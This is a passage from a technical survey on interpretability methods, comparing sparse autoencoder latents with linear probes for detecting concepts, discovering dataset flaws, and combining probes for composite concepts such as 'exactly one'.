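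One of the shifted tasks was to tell whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. Its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations of the sentences, and it did not respond at all to the French for "living room". The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not indicate this limitation. OpenAI's o1 also ranked the eight latents in this probe by how relevant their descriptions were. The latent it ranked last, described as being about scientific experiments and laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.65.

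Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting text about biological weapons. Their probes took each latent's highest strength over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share of comparisons that SAE probes won against ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But those SAE probes could read the whole text and the ordinary probes only its last token. A fairer opponent is a probe that learns two vectors, $q$ to decide how much weight each token gets and $v$ to score it:

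$$\text{score} = \sum_t \operatorname{softmax}_t(a_t \cdot q)\,(a_t \cdot v)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and the softmax turns the numbers $a_t \cdot q$ into positive weights that sum to one. With this probe available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. A blog post on the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says this happened repeatedly, with promising SAE results disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

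### What is a latent's name worth?

The SAE probes above used labels to choose their latents. People often choose latents by searching a list of their names instead, which requires no labels for the concept. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared both ways of choosing latents against supervised methods. They took 500 concepts from the published names of Gemma Scope latents and tested each method on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B.

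For each concept, the training set had 144 examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering instructions in a way that included the concept. The negative examples were the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions. The test set of about 72 examples also contained hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, this might be a text about a bank that lends money. The table gives the average AUROC for the main methods.

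| Method | Use of labelled examples | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Positive and negative | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Positive and negative | 0.940 |
| SAE latent with the best training AUROC | Positive and negative, to choose the latent | 0.917 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | Positive and negative | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its name | None | 0.695 |
| PCA | Positive only | 0.652 |

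The two SAE rows each use one latent from the same dictionary, so the gap between them comes from which latent was chosen. Choosing the latent with labels instead of by name raised the AUROC by 0.222, about 90% of the 0.247 gap between the named latent and the difference of means. This suggests that the dictionary usually contained a fairly good detector under a different name.

The test also made it easier to find a latent by name, because its concepts came from the list of names. Every concept therefore had a latent with exactly that name, whereas someone who starts with their own concept may find no match. Even so, texts written to fit a name often failed to activate the latent with that name. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic naming, which tends to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Names can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues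 found a latent that separated Italian places from others with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The 0.917 may overstate how well the chosen latents detect the concepts, though. The dictionaries had about 16,000 latents, and some of them will separate 144 examples well for reasons that have little to do with the concept. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a latent that responded to GPT-4o-mini's style would separate the two well, and only the hard negatives would reveal the problem. Word counts, which use no activations, scored 0.914, which shows how much of the task a method could solve from vocabulary alone.

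A second test separates the methods more clearly. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the examples were positive, which is more like searching through real text. They measured F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged examples that are positive) with recall $R$ (the share of positive examples that the method flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the score for the difference of means fell from 0.918 on balanced data to 0.711. Word counts fell from 0.881 to 0.529, and the named latent fell from 0.765 to 0.281. Flagging every example would score 0.67 on the balanced data, not far below the named latent's 0.765. The gap between the difference of means and word counts grew, which is evidence that activations contain information about the concepts beyond word choice.

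Wu and colleagues applied PCA only to the positive examples, so it found the largest variation among texts that all contained the concept. This helps explain its poor result, although including the negative examples made no significant difference. A variant based on differences between randomly paired examples, similar to the method of Zou and colleagues, reached 0.712. Unlike the template film reviews, these texts answered many different instructions, and the concept was rarely the main difference between them.

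The difference of means and the probe were statistically indistinguishable in this benchmark, so the simpler calculation was good enough with 144 clean examples. The examples cost less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept. But a detector trained on such data learns the concept as it appears in a language model's writing, and its score on similar texts is weak evidence of how well it would work on texts that people wrote.

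### Known features, new domains and harmful requests

Nobody knows whether the concepts in these two studies correspond to single directions in Gemma. Perhaps the SAEs found the model's real concepts, and the datasets tested for different ones. That explanation can't apply to the artificial activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where every true feature is a known direction. There, logistic regression probes trained on the 4,096 most common features had a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88.

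Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent on whichever true feature its direction matched best, which made the SAEs' task easier. But the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and a latent that has to cover several features cannot detect any one of them cleanly. The researchers chose this size because they assumed that real models also have more features than any SAE has latents. Changing the number of active latents didn't solve the problem, because with more of them active, the SAEs missed fewer features but raised more false alarms.

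For more abstract concepts, it can be difficult to find a latent that works outside the training data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether Gemma 2 represents that a question is answerable. Their main training set had 2,000 passages with questions, half of which could be answered from the passage. On similar questions, a linear probe was about 90% accurate and the best single latents about 80%. The researchers then tested both on yes/no questions, equations that might contain an unknown variable, and questions about the age of people who might or might not be celebrities.

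The results varied widely. In a late layer, the probe and several latents did well on the equations, but the latents did badly on the yes/no questions. The probe did badly on the celebrities, where a few latents did considerably better, so a linear probe does not always generalise better. In an earlier layer, some latents did well on each of these three tasks, but the search on the original training set had not selected them. Heindrich and colleagues also tried combining several latents, which improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single latent on new ones. An SAE may well have a latent that transfers, but finding it requires labels from the new domain, and the same labels could be used to train a probe.

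The clearest negative result comes from a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who studied a practical safety task, detecting user requests with harmful intent. They trained on 4,046 requests. Some were inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model drop its safeguards. Others contained harmful text for a harmless purpose, such as counting its words. For the shifted test, they used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless purposes that were not in the training data.

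The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new requests of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the shifted data. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought a probe with few latents would have less room to pick up accidental patterns. They suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat text, and training them further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

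Part of the explanation seems to be that the SAE loses information that matters more for shifted requests than for similar ones. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. It did 0.002 worse than the ordinary probe on similar requests and 0.048 worse on shifted ones.

The expectation behind the experiment may also have been wrong, because a sparse probe has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns only if those patterns have no latents of their own. An SAE has latents for question marks and full stops as well as for violence and danger, and selecting latents by how well they separate the training data does not favor the meaningful ones. Smith and colleagues also consider that "harmful intent" may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts.

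The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results and the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. This evidence is not entirely independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind and Kantamneni studies. Nearly all the results on real models also come from Gemma 2 and the same public SAEs. Improved SAEs might do better, but when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer types did only slightly better, and the trend was not statistically significant with balanced data.

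### Concepts that nobody listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept these results but reject the conclusion that SAEs are of little use. They point out that in every test above a person supplied the concept at the start, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody specified. They argue that SAEs should be used to discover unknown concepts, meaning that the researcher does not know in advance which concept answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar.

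Their main example is an earlier study by Movva and colleagues on hypothesis generation. The task is to find out what makes a news headline successful, given a set of headlines and the engagement each received. The method turns each headline into a vector with an embedding model and trains an SAE on these vectors. It then selects the latents that best predict engagement, and a language model names them. A latent named "protests or actions of dissent" becomes the hypothesis that headlines about protests receive more (or less) engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than applying the same steps without an SAE, prompting a language model, or using topic models or short word sequences. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

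The same approach has turned up concepts related to style and behaviour. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which Tjuatja and Neubig compared two sizes of the language model OLMo2. The larger model was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". In another study, Movva and colleagues searched data of the kind developers use to train chatbots for features that predicted which answers people preferred. People preferred toxic answers surprisingly often and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Someone comparing two models is unlikely to train a probe for archaic spelling unless they already suspect that the models differ in this way.

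A third kind of discovery concerns how a model produces its answer. Lindsey and colleagues, using a method closely related to SAEs, studied a model that wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Immediately after the first line, latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active. The model had apparently planned the rhyme before writing the second line, and interventions supported this. A probe for "rabbit" at that token would have shown the same thing, but researchers would have had to suspect that "rabbit" was represented there before they thought to use one.

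The faults of SAEs also matter less for discovery than for detection. Absorption makes a "dog" latent an unreliable detector, but a researcher testing whether headlines about dogs do well can take the idea from the latent, label which headlines mention dogs, and test the hypothesis with those labels. Peng and colleagues argue that once a concept has a name, researchers can annotate for it directly and no longer need its activations.

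That check is essential because searching a large dictionary produces many false leads. If none of 10,000 latents were related to engagement, about 500 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. The check therefore has to use headlines that weren't used to select the latents. Even then, it can only catch false hypotheses. If a concept has no latent, researchers never get a hypothesis about it to test, and the results don't show that it is missing.

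This kind of discovery can still need labels. Nobody labelled the headlines for protest or economic inequality, but the method required data on how much engagement each headline received. The rhyming couplet example needed no labels, but it supports learning concepts without labels more than it supports SAEs in particular. The clustering method of Cornet and colleagues, for example, can also propose concepts that nobody listed.

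### Did finding dataset flaws require an SAE?

Finding flaws in datasets is a good test of the case for unsupervised discovery, because the person looking does not know in advance what the flaws will be. It is also one of the few jobs where the researchers tried to reproduce the SAE's success with a simpler method.

Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, even though it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. It could do this because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe trained on this dataset could therefore appear to recognise machine writing while relying mostly on the last character. In three datasets of news topics, a single latent described as "mathematical or programming notation" had an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently because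 it responded to text length.

Another latent revealed wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent activated on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the labels really were ungrammatical. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. Some of these differences could be the models' mistakes, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels when CoLA's creators checked it.

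Logistic regression, the simpler method, revealed both the punctuation pattern and the wrong labels. To see what a logistic regression probe had learned about ChatGPT's writing, the researchers ran it on more than 2.5 million tokens of unrelated text. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation marks. On CoLA, the sentences that the probe most confidently called ungrammatical, despite being labelled grammatical, were again mostly mislabelled.

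On the sentences with wrong labels, the CoLA latent agreed with the language models' vote more often than logistic regression did. This makes sense, because the SAE learned its direction without the faulty labels, and the regression was trained to reproduce them. A classifier is right on these sentences exactly when it contradicts the dataset, so random guessing would score 50% and copying the labels perfectly would score zero. Over all the sentences, the latent and the regression were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. If it gained 20 percentage points on the quarter with wrong labels, for example, it would have to lose almost 7 on the other three quarters.

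These results weaken the claim that SAEs are needed to find flaws, but they do not show that the simpler method is equally good at it. The researchers tried the probe only after an SAE had found each flaw, so they already knew what to look for. A probe also mixes everything that separates the two groups into one direction, so a second, weaker flaw could easily go unnoticed, whereas an SAE gives separate latents, each with its own examples. A more informative test would hide several flaws in a dataset and count how many flaws people find with each method without being told what they are.

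Smith and colleagues had a similar experience while preparing their data on harmful requests. They noticed that one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They doubt they would have spotted this with linear probes alone, although they think other methods could have revealed it given more time. The main benefit of an SAE for finding dataset flaws therefore seems to be speed, especially if someone else has already trained it and named its latents.

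A probe has the best chance of competing with unsupervised discovery when the dataset has two labelled groups. The rhyming couplet had no such groups to train a probe on, so the case for discovery is stronger there.

### Combining the two

The costs of a method depend on the job. In this table, "dictionary" means an SAE or a set of clustered directions.

| Job | Method to try first | Labels | Compute | Naming | Coverage |
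|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a concept that people can define | Difference of means or linear probe | Examples with and without the concept | Very low | None, since the labels define the concept | One concept per probe |
| Find out why two groups of texts differ | Linear probe, then a dictionary | Group membership only | Low, unless the dictionary is new | A person reads the highest-scoring texts | The probe mixes all differences; a dictionary separates some |
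| Find concepts that predict an outcome | Dictionary | The outcome only | High for a new SAE | Only the selected directions | Limited to concepts in the dictionary |
| Survey what a model represents | Dictionary | None to find directions; some to check names | High for a new SAE, plus naming | Every direction | Broad, with unknown gaps |

People often want to find out which concepts matter before building a reliable detector for one of them. Wu and colleagues note that SAEs and supervised directions can complement each other in this way, and the results above suggest how to combine them.

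Suppose a company wants to know why users prefer one chatbot's answers, and it finds a dictionary latent that a language model has labeled "flattery". The label is still a guess. To check it, someone should read texts that activate the latent weakly as well as strongly, then write a definition of flattery that another person could apply without seeing the latent.

The next step is to label new texts according to this definition. Flattery may be rare. If 1% of answers contain it, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten flattering answers. Choosing texts that activate the latent can provide more examples, but if these are the only texts used, the training data will lack any kind of flattery that the latent misses. The sample therefore also needs flattering answers that don't activate the latent, which people can find by searching for typical phrases or generate with a language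 model. Hard negatives, such as deserved praise, are also useful.

A linear probe or a difference of means trained on these labels then replaces the latent as the detector. The most useful examples to read are those on which the probe and the latent disagree. If the probe flags a flattering answer that the latent missed, the latent was probably too narrow. If only the latent activates, either the probe has missed something or the definition leaves out part of what the latent detects. The final test should use texts from another source, because in most of these studies performance dropped most under distribution shift.

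This procedure still requires labellers who can apply the definition. It would work for flattery but not for the truth of claims they cannot judge. Such claims were the original reason for searching without labels.

The DeepMind study followed a similar sequence, but used the SAE to find a flaw in the data rather than a new concept. The SAE revealed the difference in question marks, and Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before training their final probes. They acknowledge that this made the comparison harder for the SAE, since a linear probe trained on the original data might have learned the same accidental differences and done worse on new requests. The SAE therefore contributed to the probe's AUROC of 0.999.

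## Can probes for simple concepts be combined into a probe for a composite one?

A composite concept is one defined from simpler ones, such as "small and white". Labelling examples for every composite concept takes a lot of work because simple concepts can combine in so many ways. Bird pictures that vary over ten colours, ten sizes and ten beak shapes have only 30 simple concepts but 1,000 three-way combinations. If probes for the 30 simple concepts could be combined to cover all 1,000, nobody would have to collect pictures of small white birds with hooked beaks to detect them.

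There are three ways to build a detector for it. We can add the direction for "small" to the direction for "white" and score activations against the sum. We can run both probes and combine their scores by some rule. Or we can label small white birds and train a new probe on them. Adding vectors is less of a separate method than it looks, because

$$(v_A + v_B)\cdot a = v_A \cdot a + v_B \cdot a$$

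so scoring an activation against the summed vector is the same as adding its two scores. Combining scores is more flexible, since the rule doesn't have to be a sum. A new probe can go further in another way, by using information in the activation that neither simple probe reads.

### And, or, exactly one

Suppose each probe outputs +1 when its concept is present and −1 when absent. The table shows the sum of the two outputs in each of the four cases, along with the correct answer for each composite concept.

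| Score for A | Score for B | Sum | A and B | A or B | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | No | No | No |

Adding the scores for A and B gives a probe for "A and B" with a threshold of 1, or for "A or B" with a threshold of −1. Subtracting the score for B from the score for A gives a probe for "A but not B" with a threshold of 1.

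No linear rule on the two scores can detect "exactly one" (exclusive or, XOR). Such a rule has the form $w_A s_A + w_B s_B + b$. Its outputs for the two cases where the concepts agree (both present, both absent) add up to $2b$, because the weights cancel. Its outputs for the two cases where they disagree also add up to $2b$. To detect "exactly one", the rule would have to put both disagreeing cases above some cut-off and both agreeing cases below it, so the two totals would have to differ. Multiplying the scores does work, because the product is −1 exactly when one concept is present without the other, but a product is not a linear rule.

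Real probes give graded scores, so adding them can fail even for "A and B". If A scores 3 and B scores −1, the sum is 2, which passes the cut-off of 1 even though the negative score for B means B is absent. A very white eagle would then count as small and white. Taking the minimum of the two scores avoids this, because the minimum passes a cut-off of 0 only if both scores do. Similarly, the maximum works for "or", because it passes if either score does. Ranking examples by the minimum makes sense only if both probes use comparable scales, since multiplying every score for B by ten leaves the yes/no answers at a cut-off of 0 unchanged but can change which examples rank highest.

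Probabilities have a common scale, but they don't determine the composite's probability either. Suppose a picture of a bird gets a probability of 0.8 for "white" and 0.5 for "small". If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.4. Otherwise, it can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. If ten pictures have these scores and show eight white birds and five small ones, only two birds are not white, so at least three of the small birds must be white, and all five may be. The probability of "white or small" can be anything from 0.8 to 1, and the probability of exactly one can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The figure of 0.4 requires colour and size to be independent among pictures with the same scores. They could be unrelated in birds generally and still be related among these pictures, for instance if fog makes both hard to judge and tends to push both errors the same way.

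### Do real directions add up?

All of this takes the two scores as given. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network represents "small white bird" as roughly "small" plus "white".

*Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to split composite directions into simple ones. The researchers studied a network that generates pictures of places from a vector. They found 1,280 directions that visibly changed the pictures and asked people to describe each change in their own words. The descriptions usually named several things at once, such as snow, a blue sky and cold. The researchers assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is approximately the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building", and used linear regression to find the one vector per word that best reproduced all the annotated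 directions. They acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification, because "red" means a different colour in "red hair" and "red brick".

The main early test of the assumption comes from Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*. They call concepts compositional if the vector for a combination is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts, with positive weights:

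$$R(A \text{ and } B) = w_A R(A) + w_B R(B)$$

The score for the combination is therefore a weighted sum of the scores for its parts. Concepts are grouped into attributes, such as colour and shape. Concepts from different attributes can combine ("red cube"), while those from the same attribute exclude one another.

Stein and colleagues used three small datasets with known labels. CLEVR contains computer-generated images of single objects in three shapes and three colours. A subset of CUB contains photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes. The third dataset, Truth, contains true and false statements on three topics. The image activations came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the statement activations came from Llama-2 13B Chat. They computed a reference vector for each concept by averaging the activations of all examples with that concept. They then trained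 a linear model to predict each composite concept from the scores of its parts.

The measure is mean average precision. Average precision is based on a ranking of the examples by predicted score. For each true example of the composite, it takes the share of true examples among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. The average is 1 if all the true examples come first.

| Source of the directions | CLEVR | CUB | Truth |
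|---|---|---|---|
| Class means (uses labels) | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| K-means | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Compositional Concept Extraction | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

Class means combine perfectly for coloured shapes, fairly well for birds and poorly for statements. PCA's score of 0.467 on the statements is no better than chance, since random vectors scored between 0.445 and 0.568. The results don't include probes trained directly on each composite, so we can't tell whether the class means lost accuracy on the birds because they don't combine well or because small white birds are hard to recognise by any method.

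The test also uses labeled examples of the composite concepts to fit the linear model's weights. That makes the task easier than combining two probes without any examples of the combination, although fitting a few weights takes far fewer examples than fitting thousands.

### Why good detectors can combine badly

Directions that separate simple concepts well can still combine badly. Stein and colleagues report that one unsupervised method, a form of matrix factorisation, had an average AUROC of 0.907 for the simple concepts on CLEVR but scored only 0.780 in the test on composites.

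Two directions that detect simple concepts perfectly can add up to one that barely detects their combination. Let the horizontal axis be colour, with red at $+1$ and blue at $-1$, and let the vertical axis be shape, with cubes at $+1$ and spheres at $-1$. The direction $(1, 0.9)$ detects red perfectly, since it gives 1.9 to a red cube and 0.1 to a red sphere, while both blue objects score below zero. The direction $(-0.9, -1)$ likewise detects spheres perfectly. But their sum is $(0.1, -0.1)$, which scores a red sphere at 0.2 and both a red cube and a blue sphere at 0, so a little noise would wipe out the difference. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ separate the simple concepts no more accurately, but their sum gives a red sphere 2 and both a red cube and a blue sphere 0.

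The tilted directions point almost opposite ways, while the better ones are perpendicular. Stein and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the class means on all three datasets. After they subtracted the overall average, directions from different attributes were nearly perpendicular, unlike those from the same attribute.

Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. In balanced data, the class means for red, green and blue add up to zero once the overall mean is subtracted. If three vectors of equal length add up to zero, each pair must have a cosine similarity of −0.5, regardless of the network. For the same reason, the vectors for "true" and "false" must point in opposite directions.

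Perpendicular attribute directions are more informative, but they don't prove that composites are sums, which needs a separate test. Stein and colleagues prove that directions for different attributes come out nearly perpendicular even when composites are represented by independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space. With three colours and three shapes, adding a colour direction and a shape direction would reproduce only about half of the variation among nine such vectors, because the vectors have eight degrees of freedom around their average and colour and shape account for two each. The rest of the variation would be specific to each combination.

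### Searching for directions that combine

Stein and colleagues also built an unsupervised method, Compositional Concept Extraction, around this pattern. It looks for one attribute at a time. The method starts with a random low-dimensional subspace and clusters the activations inside it. It then adjusts the subspace to make the clusters tighter and further apart, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The cluster centres become the concept directions, for example one each for red, green and blue. The method then removes that subspace from all the activations and starts again, which forces directions from different attributes to be perpendicular. The user must choose the number of attributes, the number of concepts in each and the size of the subspaces.

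The method came closest to the class means on all three datasets, with average cosine similarities of 0.99, 0.77 and 0.80, compared with at most 0.75, 0.72 and 0.69 for the other methods. It was also the best unsupervised method at rebuilding activations from the directions of the concepts they contain. The most relevant test here is predicting composites from the scores of their parts, and there it was the best unsupervised method only on CLEVR. PCA, k-means and dictionary learning did slightly better on the birds, as did k-means on the statements, though most of these gaps are too small to mean much. Outside CLEVR's artificial images, being closer to the class means did not visibly improve the predictions.

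The method did find combinations that nobody had labelled. Among the bird photographs, it found a direction for birds held in someone's hand. When the direction for white birds was added to it, the top-scoring photographs showed white birds in hands. Stein and colleagues checked such cases by looking at the top-scoring examples, so these cases show that adding directions can work, but not how often it does.

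### Which colour belongs to which shape?

CLEVR images in this test contain one object each, which hides a serious problem. Take a scene with a red square and a green circle, and another with a red circle and a green square. If activations were simply sums of concept directions, both scenes would have the same activation:

$$\text{red} + \text{square} + \text{green} + \text{circle}$$

No detector could then determine whether there is a red circle. Psychologists call this the binding problem, and people make a similar mistake when they see a crowded picture briefly.

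In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied three open models that take both images and text. For single objects, the vectors for combinations such as "red square" separated cleanly into a colour part and a shape part, much as Stein and colleagues had found. With several objects, such models can report a red circle in a scene that contains only a red square and a green circle. Savietto and colleagues also found that, in visual search and judgements of colour similarity, the models made more errors, or were less confident, when the vectors of the concepts involved overlapped more.

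Models of this kind do not merge an image into one vector. In these experiments, each image became 256 separate tokens, roughly one for each patch of the picture. So it matters when we combine the scores. Let $s_{\text{red}}(t)$ and $s_{\text{circle}}(t)$ be the two probes' scores at token $t$, and compare

$$\min\Big(\max_t s_{\text{red}}(t),\ \max_t s_{\text{circle}}(t)\Big) \quad\text{with}\quad \max_t\, \min\big(s_{\text{red}}(t),\ s_{\text{circle}}(t)\big)$$

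The left-hand rule holds for any scene with something red and something round, while the right-hand rule holds only when red and round occur in the same place. Requiring the same place should help with images, as long as each patch's activation carries information mostly about that patch. It is less reliable for text, where the activation at a word also carries information about the words before it.

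### Conceptors

A different approach replaces each direction with a matrix and defines "and", "or" and "not" as operations on matrices. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, applied it to language models, using a construction that Herbert Jaeger had originally developed for another kind of network. Collect activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ related to a concept, such as sentences with positive and negative sentiment, and compute

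$$R = \frac1N \sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \qquad C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

The matrix $C$ is the conceptor. Multiplying an activation by $C$ keeps the directions in which the collected activations are large and shrinks the others. If they have an average squared size of $\sigma$ along some principal axis, $C$ multiplies that axis by

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma + \alpha^{-2}}$$

The aperture $\alpha$ controls how much a conceptor keeps. With $\alpha = 10$, an axis with $\sigma = 1$ keeps 99% of its length, one with $\sigma = 0.01$ keeps half, and one with $\sigma = 0.0001$ keeps 1%. A conceptor is therefore a soft version of a projection, which keeps or deletes each axis entirely.

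The logical operations are

$$\neg C = I - C, \qquad C_A \wedge C_B = (C_A^{-1} + C_B^{-1} - I)^{-1}, \qquad C_A \vee C_B = \neg(\neg C_A \wedge \neg C_B)$$

for "not", "and" and "or". They need only the matrices, so people can combine conceptors without the original data. The formula for "and" is easiest to follow on a single axis that both conceptors share. If they keep fractions $a$ and $b$ of it, the combination keeps $ab/(a + b - ab)$. Two fractions of 0.9 give 0.82, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.10, so "and" behaves somewhat like a minimum. By the same calculation, "or" turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.90.

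The conceptor "and" keeps only directions that both concepts use, so for perpendicular concepts it can remove most of the activation of an example that has both. Suppose the conceptor for "white" keeps 0.9 of one axis and 0.1 of another, and the conceptor for "small" does the reverse. Their "and" keeps only 0.10 of each axis, which removes most of the activation of a small white bird, because that activation is large along both. Their "or" keeps 0.90 of each axis and preserves the activation. The "and" therefore keeps almost nothing for concepts from different attributes, even though these are the concepts that add up best as vectors.

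Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested the operations by steering Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model, on multiple-choice questions. Each question had an answer about both concepts, an answer about each concept alone and a neutral answer. They also measured the overlap between the concepts' subspaces on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap was about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, and about 0.50 for views on abortion and views on LGBTQ rights.

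For abortion and LGBTQ rights, "and" raised the average probability of the answer about both from 0.29 to 0.34. "Abortion and not LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the answer about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. For politics and sentiment, "and" raised the probability of the answer about both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose that answer more often. "Sentiment and not politics" raised the probability of the answer about sentiment alone from 0.27 to 0.33, mostly by lowering that of the neutral answer.

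They conclude that "and" needs overlapping concepts, which fits the geometry. The probabilities support this less well, because "and" gained 6 percentage points on the pair with little overlap and 5 on the pair with more. There were only two pairs, and the results are for the best settings of each method. The conceptors also may not be very specific to their concepts. At $\alpha = 10$, the fractions kept on the Gemma models summed to more than 196 out of a possible 200, so the conceptor kept nearly every direction spanned by its 200 training sentences, including those for topic and style. These experiments measured steering, so they don't show whether a combination of conceptors would detect a composite concept.

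### Exclusive or in language models

No linear rule on the scores for A and B can detect "exactly one", but a new linear probe on the whole activation may be able to. This requires the network to represent the exclusive or along its own direction. Doing so for unrelated features seems wasteful, and *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to show that language models don't do it.

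The experiment used 1,500 plain statements, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and 1,500 negated ones, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half of the sentences began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". The author trained probes on the activation of Llama-2-13B at the final full stop. One probe had to detect whether a sentence began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. Answering yes whenever a sentence had at least one of these features would be right in three of the four cases, so the figure to beat is 75% rather than 50%. The probe was nearly perfect on sentences held back from training. So were the probes for every other pair of features the author tried, including whether a text contained "true" or "false" and whether it ended in "banana" or "shed".

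The geometry is the same as in the Banana experiment, where an interaction between the answer and the added word misled PCA. Let $s$ and $u$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for the two features, let $X$ be the direction of their interaction, and write the activation as

$$a = sA + uB + suX$$

The product $su$ is $-1$ exactly when only one feature is present, so a probe can detect exclusive or along $X$. If $X$ is zero, the four cases form a parallelogram and no linear probe can detect it. In a 5,120-dimensional space, even a short $X$ may be enough if it is consistent.

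People disagree about where the interaction comes from. It could be a side effect of passing information through many nonlinear layers. To test this, the author shuffled the model's weights, which kept their overall statistics but destroyed what the model had learned. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but probes for their exclusive or no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. Another commenter passed artificial features through small random networks and found that exclusive or appeared only when the input contained many copies of each feature. So nonlinearity alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the interaction.

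One explanation proposed in the comments is that features interfere with each other. A model has limited capacity, so the parts of the network that compute one feature also help compute others, and each feature comes out slightly differently depending on which others are present. Another explanation is that early layers may compute many combinations because later layers might use some of them. This is plausible for "not", since the truth of a statement depends on whether the city matches the country and on whether the sentence contains "not". A use for combining "true" with "banana" is harder to see. The author gave most weight to a different explanation, in which the model computes many useful features that each happen to correlate a little with the combination, and the probe adds up these weak signals.

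The finding may not generalize. A commenter tried something similar on another model, putting "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews. Probes detected the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on the exclusive or of the two, which is the score a probe for "or" would get. The commenter had low confidence in this result. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, people found that a probe for exclusive or beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

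If models had a direction for the exclusive or of every set of features, twenty features would add more than a million directions. Most of the discussion rests on the assumption that the effect fades quickly with more than two features, but the experiments mainly tested pairs. Even for pairs, the exclusive or explained less of the variance in the activations than the features themselves. "Not" appeared in the first principal component and "Alice" in the third, while their exclusive or became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

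### When one feature never varies

This interaction matters for ordinary probes too. Suppose we train a probe for A on data in which B is always absent, so $u = -1$. The training activations are then

$$a = s(A - X) - B$$

and the natural direction to learn is $A - X$. Now use the probe on data where B is always present. The activations become $s(A + X) + B$. If the three directions are perpendicular, the score is

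$$(A - X)\cdot a = s\,\big(\|A\|^2 - \|X\|^2\big)$$

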